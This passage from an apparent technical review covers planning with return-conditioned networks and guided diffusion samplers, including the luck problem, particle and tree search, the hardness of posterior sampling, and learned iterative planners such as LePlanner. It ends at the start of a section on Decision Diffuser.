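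In one experiment, the data came from a dot that wandered around a plane, drifting towards the top right. A penalty zone surrounded the goal, so nearly every trajectory that reached the goal lost more points than it gained. Return-conditioned networks never learned to earn a positive return there, but they did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal. On standard benchmarks, methods that use dynamic programming did better in most comparisons, by a wide margin in mazes where the recorded behavior was very random. Decision Transformer did better on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where the data were good but scarce.

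### The luck problem

Suppose the records contain two options equally often. One is a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 1 on average. The other always pays 5. The user wants as much as possible and therefore asks for a return of 10.

Only the gamble has ever paid 10, so given a return of 10, the posterior probability of the gamble is 1. A perfectly trained network that is asked for 10 therefore chooses the gamble every time and collects 1 on average. If the user asks for 5 instead, the network chooses the sure option and collects 5.

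The rejection sampler makes the same mistake, even though its search is exact. It needs twenty tries on average to get a return of 10, and every option it keeps is the gamble. The mistake therefore comes from the target rather than from imitation or the network's lack of lookahead. Both systems correctly identify the option people took when the return was 10, but that isn't the option with the highest average return.

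The exponential score also prefers the gamble, for the reason Tolpin gave. The original courier example doesn't have this problem because its condition, arriving before noon, is exactly what the user wants, and h already averages over good and bad traffic.

An exact search is therefore useful for diagnosing why a network gives a bad plan, at least on problems small enough to allow one. If the search returns the same bad plan, the condition needs changing. If it finds a better plan under the same condition, the network has learned the posterior badly.

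Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how this affects trained systems. In their simplest test, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. Among trajectories with a reward of 1, a third took the second action. A network that imitates those trajectories averages −0.17, and more data will never improve it. Earlier benchmarks had mostly hidden the problem because they were deterministic or close to it.

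They also proved when a goal is safe to condition on. Given the history so far, knowing that the goal was eventually reached must not change the probabilities of what the world does next. "The person chose the gamble" meets this condition because it depends only on the action, but "the return was 10" doesn't, because it implies that the gamble paid off.

### Better targets

The simplest remedy is to ask for less. This works in the example, but the user must know in advance what can be achieved reliably. Other remedies change the label.

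Russo's version scales every return to between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability of success, so a return of 10 always counts as a success, a return of 5 does half the time, and a return of 0 never does. The sure option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the gamble with probability 0.1. Given success, the probability of the sure option is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Choosing the sure option that often raises the average return to 4.33, from 3 for the random choices in the records. A second round, starting from the improved behavior, raises it to about 4.85.

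Russo proved that exact conditioning on such labels never makes the average worse. In a one-step choice, the relative gain is the square of the standard deviation of the options' success rates divided by their mean. Here that is (0.2/0.3)², or 44%, which matches the rise from 3 to 4.33. The method's weakness is that each round may improve the result only slightly. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between picking at random and always picking the better one.

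This helps explain an example that Brandfonbrener and colleagues count as a failure. With illustrative numbers, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the data, and a bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each supplies 9 successes per hundred trajectories, so a network that imitates successes picks either with probability one half. It succeeds half the time, which is far below the 90% it could have reached but far above the 18% in the data, Russo's standard. The luck problem doesn't arise here, because the user wants success. The posterior still weights each action by how often it appears in the data, as it did when it ranked courier route B above C.

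People often speed up learning by imitating only trajectories whose return exceeds a threshold. Russo simulated this with 99 volatile options worth 0.5 on average and one steady option worth 0.9. Moderately high thresholds did better than the faithful labels, because the steady option nearly always passed and the others mostly didn't. At very high thresholds, the samples that passed were mainly lucky draws from volatile options, and the result was worse than picking at random.

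ESPER, a system by Paster and colleagues, first sorts trajectories into clusters, and its training penalizes any clustering that helps predict what the world will do next. It then labels each trajectory with its cluster's average return and trains a policy on those labels. In the two-option example, an ideal clustering would put all gambles, winning and losing, in one cluster labeled 1. The sure option would be labeled 5, and nothing would be labeled 10. The policy learns by ordinary imitation and doesn't have to compare the two options' averages, because the labeling step has already computed them.

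"You Can't Count on Luck" compares ESPER with Decision Transformer and CQL, a method that learns the value of actions. A score of 1 is the highest average any policy can achieve.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Recent work is still trying to correct the return labels used for conditioning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that in games, a high return may only mean that the opponent in the recorded data played badly. To address this, an earlier system conditioned on the return an action earns against the strongest reply, but that return is accurate only if the game involves no chance. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) treats Decision Transformer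 as a family of policies, one for each target return, and uses action-value estimates to align the targets.

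## How does steering at sampling time search for a plan?

A return-conditioned network can only take the kind of target in its training labels. If the user later wants a walking robot to go fast and also put less load on one leg, someone has to relabel the data and train again. Steering at sampling time leaves the trained denoiser unchanged and adds the new goal through a guide in the loop that calls it.

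### Diffuser's sampling loop

Janner and colleagues trained *Diffuser*'s denoiser and its reward-predicting guide, J, on the same recorded trajectories. The guide practiced on noisy versions of them, because it would have to score half-finished plans. The planning program then runs this loop:

1. Observe the current state and fill the whole plan array with random noise.
2. Run the denoiser on the array to get μ, the average of the slightly cleaner plans that could come next.
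3. Compute ∇J(μ), the direction in which small changes to the plan raise its predicted reward fastest. Shift μ that way and add fresh noise.
4. Overwrite the first state of the plan with the robot's actual state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.
6. Carry out the first action, then return to step 1 from the new state.

In symbols, with i counting down the denoising steps, step 3 draws the next draft from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution:

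τⁱ⁻¹ ~ N( μ + α Σ ∇J(μ), Σ )

Σ is the variance of the noise added at that step. It also multiplies the gradient, so the same gradient moves the plan further in early steps, when there is more noise. α sets the guide's strength. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for nearly all their walking tasks, but 0.0001 for one. A user with two goals can add the gradients of two guides.

Without step 4, the denoiser could produce a plan that starts somewhere other than the robot's current position. Step 6 adds a lot of computation, since the robot needs a complete new plan for every action. With 20 denoising steps, each plan takes 20 runs of the denoiser and 20 gradients. Much of this work is avoidable, because a good plan changes little from one moment to the next. Janner and colleagues added some noise to the previous plan and denoised it again, instead of starting from pure noise. A tenth of the usual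 denoising steps then gave nearly the same performance.

### Reaching a goal by inpainting

If the goal is a place, *Diffuser* doesn't need a guide. Janner and colleagues adapted inpainting, an image-editing method in which the user keeps some pixels and a diffusion model fills in the rest, to trajectories. After every denoising step, *Diffuser* writes the start into the first column of the trajectory array and the goal into the last. The denoiser works mainly from neighboring time steps, so the influence of the two fixed ends spreads inwards over many denoising steps, until the middle of the plan is consistent with both.

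The Maze2D test gave a reward only at the goal, which could be hundreds of moves away. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. *Diffuser* averaged 119.5 over three mazes, while IQL, a method that learns the value of actions from recorded data, averaged 47.0. When the goal changed in every episode, *Diffuser* scored 129.4 without retraining and IQL fell to 16.9. MPPI, a conventional planner that samples control sequences and favors those that score best, scored 21.5 even though it had a perfect simulator of the maze. Random controls hardly ever reach a distant goal, so its samples rarely differed in reward.

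These results from 2022 made diffusion planning popular but did not hold in harder mazes. In later tests by Yoon and colleagues, *Diffuser* reached the goal in 58% of runs in medium mazes, 44% in large ones and none in giant ones.

Nothing outside the network scored or compared routes in the Maze2D experiment. The denoiser had learned from recordings of a controller travelling between random locations, so its routes could have come from training, an internal search or both.

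### Climbing with noise

Step 3 of the loop combines a gradient with random noise. An older method, Langevin dynamics, does this in a simpler setting where one can check the answer. It starts from a finished candidate x and repeats:

x ← x + η g(x) + √(2η) z

Here η is the step size, z is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and g is the gradient of log(prior × score).

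Suppose that a plan is a single number x with prior N(0, 1), and that the guide is −(x − 3)²/2, which is highest at 3. The log posterior is then −x²/2 − (x − 3)²/2 plus a constant, and its gradient is g(x) = 3 − 2x. The posterior is normal with variance 0.5 and mean 1.5, halfway between the prior's mean and the guide's peak. From x = 0, a step of size 0.1 moves the sample's mean to 0.3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The mean is 0.54 after the second step and 1.34 after the tenth.

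Without noise, x would climb to 1.5 and stay there, which gives the most probable plan rather than a sample from the posterior. The noise spreads repeated runs over the posterior, but with a step size of 0.1 their variance is 0.556 instead of the correct 0.5. A step size of 0.01 gives 0.505 but needs about ten times as many steps. The method is exact only in the limit of many small steps.

Doubling the guide's weight changes the gradient to 6 − 3x and the target to N(2, 1/3), so the plans are closer to 3 and more alike. Users of guided samplers increase the weight to get this effect, but in a diffusion model the samples match the intended target less exactly.

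### Why the usual guide is biased

Langevin dynamics scores finished candidates, while a diffusion guide has to steer unfinished drafts. The correct score for a draft is the average of h over all the finished plans it could become. This average takes a lot of computation, so most methods instead use the denoiser to predict the average finished plan and score that one plan.

In the pillar example, a draft may be equally compatible with passing on the left and on the right. Both plans are safe, so if h is 1 for safe plans and 0 for collisions, the draft should score 1. But the shortcut scores the average of the two plans, which runs into the pillar, so it gives the draft a 0. Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference*, proved that, under mild conditions on h, the shortcut fails for some drafts at every intermediate noise level. More computation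 doesn't help, because the sampler converges to the wrong distribution.

*Diffuser* avoids this shortcut by training its guide on noisy plans, but least-squares training causes a subtler problem. The guide learns the average reward that a draft leads to, whereas the exponential score h = exp(reward) requires the logarithm of the average of exp(reward). If a draft is equally likely to lead to a reward of 0 or 2, the average reward is 1, but the required value is about 1.43. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, describe how to avoid this by training the network on exp(reward) and taking the logarithm afterwards.

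Even a perfect guide gives the wrong gradient when the user doubles its weight. Suppose that draft X always leads to a plan with h = 0.5, while draft Y leads to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, so doubling the gradient favors neither draft. But doubling the weight on finished plans means squaring h, and the average of the squares is 0.25 for X and 0.41 for Y, so the correct sampler would favor Y. Geyfman and colleagues show that this mismatch arises for any guide that isn't constant, and that it also affects classifier-free guidance, where the denoiser takes the condition as an input.

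Their remedy is to estimate the average from K finished samples of every draft. The bias disappears as K grows, but with N denoising steps this takes K·N(N − 1)/2 extra runs of the denoiser. For N = 20 and K = 10, that is 1,900 runs on top of the usual 20, though a fast model that finishes a draft in one or a few runs would need far fewer.

### Drawing several plans and comparing them

The simplest method that compares alternatives is best-of-N, which draws N plans, scores them and keeps the best. It takes N times as much compute as drawing one plan, but the draws can run in parallel and the method doesn't require the gradient of the score.

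Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N draws, which differs from sampling from the posterior. With ten draws in the courier example, it picks route C, which has the highest chance of success, with a probability of 65%, the chance that C is drawn at least once. C's posterior probability is only 35%. As N grows, the probability of picking C approaches 1. If the scores are right, best-of-N makes the courier more likely to arrive on time, with a probability of about 0.75 for ten draws, against 0.53 for a posterior sample. Importance sampling also draws N plans, but picks one at random with probability proportional to h, which gives exact posterior samples in the limit of large N.

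Both methods have diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation for this average gain, √(2 log K) standard deviations for a large number of draws K.

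Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, changes one plan repeatedly instead of drawing many independent ones. In its best-known form, the Metropolis algorithm, the program proposes an alternative and accepts it with a probability that depends on how it compares with the current plan. If the courier program proposes routes from the prior, it always accepts a change from A to C but accepts a change from C to A with probability 0.1/0.9, or 11%. In the long run, the share of time it spends on each route equals that route's posterior probability. The same accept-or-reject test can remove the step-size error from Langevin dynamics.

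The long run may be too long to be practical. A random new plan for a long trajectory is nearly always worse than the current one, so practical proposals make small changes. A chain that starts with a plan to the left of the pillar then has to pass through a series of plans that hit the pillar before it reaches the right side, and it may stay on the left for the whole run.

### Copying promising drafts

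Particle methods, such as the one Garrett and colleagues used on partial plans, replace bad candidates with copies of promising ones. Feynman-Kac steering, the version by Singhal and colleagues, does this while denoising k drafts, called particles, in parallel. At chosen steps, it predicts the finished sample from each draft and scores the prediction. It then draws k drafts with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, which depend on these scores.

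Each draft's weights must multiply to the correct final weight, exp(λ × reward), where λ sets the strength of the steering. One choice is to weight each draft at each check by exp(λ × the change in its score since the last check). With λ = 1, a draft whose score rises from 0 to 1 and then to 3 gets weights of e¹ and e², which multiply to e³, so the intermediate score cancels out. A poor early score therefore wastes particles but causes no lasting bias, and the method is exact in the limit of large k.

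The same correction can compensate for a biased gradient. The program uses the gradient to propose the next draft, then multiplies the weight by the probability of that draft under the plain denoiser divided by its probability under the guided one. The twisted diffusion sampler (2023) combines guidance and particles in this way, and *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) lists it as exact in the limit of many particles.

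Singhal and colleagues tested their method on images. They steered with a network that predicts human preferences, and measured separately how faithfully the images followed the prompts:

| Sampler | Prompt fidelity | Preference score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.44 | 0.187 | 2.4 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.668 | 20 |
| Four particles | 0.54 | 0.898 | 8.1 |
| Four particles with gradient | 0.56 | 1.290 | 55 |

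The particle results are for the best of the four final images. Ordinary best-of-4 already reached 0.52 on prompt fidelity, which accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Copying drafts matters more when good samples are rare. In a test of whether steering could expose rare bad behavior, eight particles raised a language diffusion model's share of toxic texts from 0.3% to 64.7%, well above best-of-N. Copying also reduces diversity, because after a few rounds all the surviving drafts may descend from one.

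### Searching a tree of partial plans

Unlike a particle method, tree search can return to a draft it has set aside. Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion (Yoon and colleagues) builds a plan from subplans, and each branch of its tree sets the guidance strength for the next subplan. The default choices are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. At 0 the denoiser explores the maze by imitating the recorded behavior, and at 2 the guide steers the subplan strongly towards the goal.

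To pick a branch, the program uses a rule that balances results against curiosity. It chooses the branch j with the highest value of

Vⱼ + β √( log N / Nⱼ )

where Vⱼ is the branch's average score so far, Nⱼ counts the visits to it, N counts the visits to its parent, and β sets how much exploration to do. Take β = 0.5, with one branch that averages 0.6 after 20 visits and another that averages 0.4 after 2. The totals are 0.80 and 1.02, so the program tries the second branch again although its results have been worse.

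The table gives success rates in mazes where the robot is a simple moving point.

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diffuser*, one plan | 58% | 44% | 0% |
| *Diffuser*, best of many plans | 60% | 34% | 4% |
| Greedy tree, 5 choices per branch | 62% | 40% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The method in the second row used about as many denoising steps as the one in the last row, so computation alone doesn't explain the difference. The greedy tree kept the best-looking subplan at each stage and never backtracked. Giving it 20 choices instead of 5 didn't help.

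The tree accounts for only part of the improvement, however. The full system also finishes the early subplans before the late ones, whereas *Diffuser* denoises the whole plan at the same rate. In a separate comparison on giant mazes, this schedule alone succeeded in 34% of runs, the tree alone in 18%, and the two together in 100%. The two plausibly depend on each other, because returning to a branch is useful only if its early part is settled enough to build on.

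The method is less reliable when parts of the system other than the plan are also weak. With two cubes to move, it succeeded in 22% of runs, and in 50% when it replanned along the way. Replacing the controller that carried out the moves raised the success rate to 78%.

Tree search is also slow, because the number of possible branches grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Five choices at each of five levels give 3,125 branches. In *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured 264 seconds per plan for tree search in the giant maze, against 6.4 for *Diffuser*. They cut this to 2.4 seconds by exploring many branches in parallel and planning with only every few states of the trajectory. Success did not fall in the giant maze, but it fell from 98% to 80% in the large maze. They attribute the drop to thinned-out training data that contained too few starting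 positions.

The methods so far differ both in what they converge to and in what they compare:

| Method | Main cost | With unlimited computation | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | A gradient per denoising step | Usually still biased | None |
| Langevin dynamics | Many small gradient steps | Posterior | None |
| Metropolis algorithm | Many proposals in sequence | Posterior | Current plan and one proposal |
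| Best-of-N | N complete samples | Highest-scoring plan | Finished plans |
| Importance sampling | N complete samples | Posterior | Finished plans |
| Particle resampling | k samples plus scoring | Posterior | Drafts |
| Tree search | Many partial samples | A high-scoring plan, not a posterior sample | Partial plans |

### Spending a fixed budget

Computation is usually limited, so it matters where the search happens. Cao and colleagues studied samplers that try several noise samples at each denoising step and keep the one whose predicted result scores best. They showed that, for small steps, the expected gain from trying K candidates is approximately the step's sensitivity times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Sensitivity measures how much the score varies between candidates.

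Suppose there are two steps with sensitivities of 3 and 1, and a budget of six candidates. Giving each step three candidates yields an expected gain of about 3.39. Giving the sensitive step four and the other two raises the gain to 3.65, but a split of five and one yields only 3.49, because a fifth candidate at the sensitive step adds less than a second candidate at the other. In experiments with three families of diffusion samplers, uneven splits matched the quality of even ones with 20% to 50% fewer function evaluations.

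The program can estimate the sensitivities from the scores computed so far, but it can't predict how they will change. Cao and colleagues construct two cases that look the same for the first half of the process. In one, searching during the second half doesn't help, while in the other it helps twice as much as during the first. Any rule for allocating the budget does badly in at least one of these cases. They therefore set a budget in advance from typical cases and adjust it only slightly during sampling.

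### Removing plans whose parts don't fit

Good scheduling doesn't help if all the candidates are impossible, which happens often in the setting that Mishra, He and colleagues (2026) study in *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning*. They build long plans from a denoiser trained only on short ones, by overlapping the short plans and averaging the denoiser's predictions in the overlaps. If there is an upper and a lower route to the goal, the first short plan may take the upper route and the last may take the lower one. The short plans in between then average the two routes and produce moves that no robot can make.

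The program keeps a population of long plans. At each denoising step it repeatedly adds and removes noise, which lets information travel from one short piece of a plan to the next. It then estimates how probable each piece is under the denoiser, discards the plans with improbable pieces, and copies the rest. In one robot task of seven steps, simple averaging never succeeded, with or without the repeated noising. Adding the discarding step to both raised the success rate to 48%. In a giant maze, simple averaging succeeded in 29% of trials, adding the repeated noising raised this to 78%, and adding the discarding step raised it to 87%, so most of the improvement there came from the exchange of information between pieces.

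In this system, the denoiser both generates the plans and supplies the scores for judging them, while an outside program compares the plans and chooses among them. A network can evidently contain the information needed to identify a bad plan and still produce one when it runs without the search.

When Mishra and colleagues gave the simple method the correct sequence of skills, it succeeded in 64% of trials on the same seven-step task. On a harder task of the same length, the simple method succeeded in 48% of trials when given the correct sequence, while the search succeeded in 18% without being given it. The search therefore recovers much, but not all, of what a human planner could have supplied.

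### Posteriors that no method can sample quickly

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that no sampler is both fast and exact on every problem if one-way functions exist. These functions, which modern cryptography relies on, are easy to compute but on average take impractically long to invert.

A lock could have many dials and a display that shows a scrambled code of their settings. Recording examples is easy, since one can turn the dials at random and write down the settings and the display. A diffusion model could learn to generate such records. But generating a record with a particular display requires finding settings that produce it, and any correct answer breaks the code. Finding even one suitable plan is as hard as sampling from the posterior.

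The proof takes more work because the difficulty mustn't come from a bad denoiser. Gupta and colleagues require a prior for which a network of moderate size can accurately compute the denoising directions at every noise level, so that unconditional sampling is fast. Here "moderate" and "fast" mean that size and time grow no faster than a power of the number of entries, d. They hide each bit of the code in the fine spacing of otherwise ordinary random numbers, where a little noise erases it. The condition is a set of m noisy linear measurements, which here reveal some of the entries. Even if the sampler is allowed to be slightly off and to fail completely one time in ten, the time it needs grows faster than any power of d.

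Under the stronger assumption that some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, the sampler takes time exponential in m. Rejection sampling, the method from the courier example, is then close to the best possible in general. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) mentions a second hardness proof, by Bruna and Han, which uses a model of magnetism instead of cryptography.

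The result applies to guides and also to inpainting a route to a goal, because fixing the last state of a trajectory also reveals some of its entries. A fast method must give wrong answers on some problems of this kind. Gupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion for particle methods, which become exact as the number of particles grows but sometimes need an impractical number of them.

Training doesn't remove this limit. If a network could learn to sample these posteriors after a reasonable amount of training, then training and running it would be a fast way to break the code. A table with an answer for every code would work, but it would have about 2ᵐ entries. Ruling out a small network produced by an astronomical amount of training requires a further assumption, common in cryptography, that no small circuit can invert the function. The theorem covers every algorithm, so an internal search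 faces the same limit as an external one.

This result describes the worst case, and most mazes don't have this cryptographic structure. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) argues that only finding the right region may be hard. In a simplified version of the lock problem, a rough estimate of the hidden settings is enough to identify them, after which only an easy local adjustment is needed. A planner that already has a rough route, whether from training or from a search, may therefore be able to refine it correctly with little computation.

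### When the search exploits the guide

A better search can also produce worse plans. Janner and colleagues note that strong optimizers exploit errors in learned models, so their plans often look more like adversarial examples (inputs someone has altered so that a network gives a wrong output) than good trajectories. A planner can create an adversarial example without anyone intending it, just by searching for the highest score.

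Ordinary errors in the guide's scores are fairly harmless. If the true quality of plans and the guide's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring plan out of 100 appears 3.5 points above average but is really only 1.8 above, which is still better than a random plan. Rare large errors are more dangerous. If one plan in a thousand goes through a wall and the guide mistakenly gives it the highest score, best-of-10 picks such a plan about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always does.

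The prior offers some protection against the guide's errors. Suppose the prior gives the wall plan a probability of one in a billion, and the guide scores this plan 10 and every other plan 0. With h = exp(score), the plan's posterior probability is about 0.00002. If the user doubles the guide's weight, the probability rises to 33%. That is a reason to keep the weight low, but the right value depends on how large the guide's errors are, which the user seldom knows.

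In a mild example from the image results of Singhal and colleagues, gradient steering more than tripled the preference score it was optimizing but raised prompt fidelity only from 0.44 to 0.45. An engineer can check for the same pattern in plans by scoring them with a second guide that wasn't used in the search or, better, in a simulator.

Gradients can push a draft towards regions that the denoiser never saw in training. Farahbakhsh, Kunde and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction*, describe pure gradient guidance as brittle for this reason and because it amplifies early mistakes. They choose between drafts instead, and compare them within small groups so that one early high scorer doesn't displace the rest. They also found that the search needs an informative score. When they reconstructed damaged images without side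 information, such as another photograph of the same person, drawing more candidates barely improved the results and sometimes made them worse.

Janner and colleagues' remedy was to combine the model and the planner, so that every step towards a higher reward also passes through a denoiser that favors realistic trajectories. As evidence, they used *Diffuser* only as a simulator inside conventional planners such as MPPI, where it did no better than random. They conclude that *Diffuser* works well because of the combination rather than because it predicts accurately. But MPPI also did badly in the mazes with a perfect simulator, which has no errors to exploit. The experiment shows that the denoiser is a poor substitute for a simulator in that kind of search, but not how much of the failure was due to the planner exploiting the model's errors.

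## What lies between a one-pass policy and an explicit search?

Inference can be both amortized and iterative, because a program can call a trained network many times and have it correct its previous answer each time.

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, built such a system for the variational autoencoder, whose encoder normally gives its approximate posterior in one pass. Write λ for the parameters of that posterior and L for a score that rises as they fit better. Ordinary gradient ascent and the learned version are:

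Gradient ascent: λ ← λ + α ∇L(λ)

Learned update: λ ← f_φ(λ, ∇L(λ))

Training adjusts the weights φ so that a few such updates lead to a good score on many images. An ordinary encoder is roughly the special case with a single update. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) describes the repeated version as learned negative feedback, since each update responds to the error remaining after the previous one.

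The single-number plan used earlier for Langevin dynamics shows what such an update can learn. The prior is N(0, 1), the guide is highest at m, and the most probable plan is m/2. The gradient at x is m − 2x. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent covers a fifth of the remaining distance to m/2. A network trained on many values of m could learn to multiply the gradient by 0.5, which reaches m/2 in one step from any x.

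Suppose the user doubles the guide's weight, which moves the most probable plan to 2m/3. A network that learned to output m/2 directly will still output m/2. The learned update receives a gradient that reflects the new weight, so although it overshoots, it halves its error with every step. At four times the original weight, it overshoots so far that the error grows by half each time. A learned update can therefore work for some objectives that were not in its training, but not for all of them.

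Marino and colleagues' network reached better estimates on handwritten digits than conventional optimizers did, and in fewer steps. They trained it with 16 updates, but its estimates stayed stable over hundreds. The final models were only slightly better than those with a one-pass encoder on digits but clearly better on news text, where perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 323 to 285.

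*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) used the same method to choose actions for simulated robots, with five updates per action. Runs from different random starting points sometimes ended at different good actions, which a policy network with a single bell-shaped output can't represent. When the researchers replaced the learned value estimate with one based on a world model, the update worked immediately. The more accurate optimization led the robots to try better actions during training, but it made almost no difference to their performance at test time. It also made the robots better at exploiting errors in the value estimate, so the researchers had to make that estimate more pessimistic.

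### LePlanner, step by step

Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, apply a learned update to whole plans. A frozen encoder turns each camera image into 192 numbers, and a frozen world model predicts the next 192 numbers from recent ones and a block of five actions. A plan consists of five blocks. The program works as follows:

1. Encode the last three images and an image of the goal.
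2. Run the planning network once to get an initial plan, with no prediction of where it leads.
3. Feed the plan to the world model block by block, which gives five predicted states.
4. Compute the distance from each predicted state to the goal, as the mean squared difference between their 192 numbers.
5. Give the plan, the predicted states and the distances to the planning network, and add the correction it returns, scaled by a learned step size.
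6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the plan has had three corrections.
7. Carry out the first block, or all five, and start again from the new images.

This takes four passes through the world model, each predicting five transitions, or 20 transitions per plan. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common search method for such world models. In each of 30 rounds, it draws 300 random plans, simulates them, and shifts its sampling distribution towards the best ones, for a total of 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predicted transitions.

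The table gives *LePlanner*'s success rates and its speed relative to CEM. In TwoRooms, an agent must go through a doorway. In PushT, it must push a T-shaped block into position. In Reacher, a simulated arm must reach a given pose, and in Cube, a simulated arm must move a cube.

| Task | Success, replanning after 1 block | Success, replanning after 5 blocks | Times faster than CEM (1 block / 5 blocks) |
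|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | 100% | 100% | 49 / 17 |
| PushT | 94% | 88% | 36 / 7 |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 18 / 4 |
| Cube | 82% | 92% | 9 / 3 |

The speedup is far smaller than the 2,250-fold reduction in transitions, partly because CEM can simulate its 300 plans in parallel. CEM therefore runs only 150 transitions in sequence, compared with 20 for *LePlanner*.

Bansal and colleagues report 98% success on PushT in their abstract but 94% in their main results. The 98% comes from the best of eleven sets of test problems, according to their appendix. Success over all eleven averaged 94.5% with replanning after every block and 87.5% with replanning after five, so the table's figures for PushT are typical. The 92% for Cube is less typical because results ranged from 76% to 92% over six sets, but *LePlanner* beat CEM by at least 12 percentage points on each.

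CEM succeeded in 34% of PushT trials when it replanned after every block, and in 90% when it replanned after every five blocks. *LePlanner* did much better than CEM at the short interval and two percentage points worse at the long one, a difference of one trial out of 50.

### How much of the search is left?

*LePlanner* computes an explicit score, the distance from each predicted state to the goal. But it makes one plan and revises it without comparing the versions. It returns the last version without scoring it, even if an earlier one was better.

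This matters if someone runs the loop for longer than in training. The predicted result improved up to the fifth correction and got worse from the sixth, while the plan kept changing. By contrast, CEM normally benefits from more rounds, and Marino and colleagues' update at least stayed stable. Keeping the best plan found so far would avoid the problem with almost no extra computation, and would reintroduce a small amount of search.

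The initial plan accounts for most of the progress toward the goal. In one test on 256 held-out cases, the predicted final distance from the goal was 0.058 for the initial plan and 0.026, 0.017 and 0.015 after the three corrections. The starting distance in similar tests was between 0.5 and 0.7, so the initial plan, which the network made with no prediction to work from, already covered about nine tenths of it.

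An early failure shows how much the network's use of the distances depends on its training. Bansal and colleagues first trained the network mainly to be at the goal at the end of the plan. It succeeded in 88% of PushT trials when it carried out whole plans, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block. Even when the goal was one block away, the plan came closest to it at the fifth block, so each replanning postponed the arrival again. They fixed this by training the network to arrive as early as the recorded trajectory did. They didn't need to change its inputs, because the distances already contained the information that the plan was late. The network had just learned corrections that didn't make the plan arrive sooner.

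An experimenter could test whether the corrections depend on the predictions by giving the network the predicted states and distances of some other plan. If its corrections stayed equally good, the network would be revising the plan from a stored mapping, without using the feedback. If they got worse, the network would be using the feedback, much as a guided sampler uses a gradient. Unlike a gradient step, a learned correction can be large. It could move a route from the left of the pillar to the right in one step, and the program's record wouldn't show whether the network had compared the two sides.

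### A learned start and an ordinary finish

Another compromise uses the network only for a first guess. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* proposed starting an iterative optimizer from an amortized policy's output, so that the optimizer only has to adapt that output to the current state.

*Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (Zheng, Hirtz and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to restoring damaged images. Its diffusion sampler solves a small optimization problem at each denoising step. A network predicts the solution, and a few gradient steps on the actual objective then improve it. Before these steps, the sampler discards the prediction if it scores worse than the standard starting point.

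The network made sampling 1.2 to 2.2 times faster at the same quality. On a type of blur it wasn't trained on, the results were about as good as without the network, and sometimes better. *LePlanner* has no such safeguard, but its speedup is much larger. These results are for image restoration, but the same check would work for any planner that can score its first guess.

### Classifier-free guidance

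In the methods so far, the score is outside the network. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced for diffusion models in 2022, gets the guide's direction from the denoiser itself. During training, the denoiser receives each trajectory's condition y, such as its return, but the program sometimes replaces y with a blank, ∅. The denoiser therefore learns to predict the noise both with and without the condition. At each sampling step, the program asks for both predictions for the current draft x and combines them:

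ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω [ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅)]

With ω = 0 the sampler ignores the condition, with ω = 1 it uses the conditional prediction, and with larger values it extrapolates beyond that prediction. If the prediction for an entry is 0.3 without the condition and 0.5 with it, ω = 1.5 gives 0.6.

This works because of Bayes' rule:

log p(x | y) − log p(x) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the difference between the two predictions is, up to sign and scale, the gradient of log p(y | x) that a separately trained guide would supply.

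The courier table can do the same if it stores both the habits (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the posterior (0.27, 0.38, 0.35). Dividing the posterior by the habits gives each route's relative chance of success. Multiplying the posterior by that ratio and rescaling puts route C at 59%, the same figure that squaring the chance of success gave earlier. This strengthens the preference for success using only the two stored columns, without trying or comparing any routes.

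### Decision Diffuser

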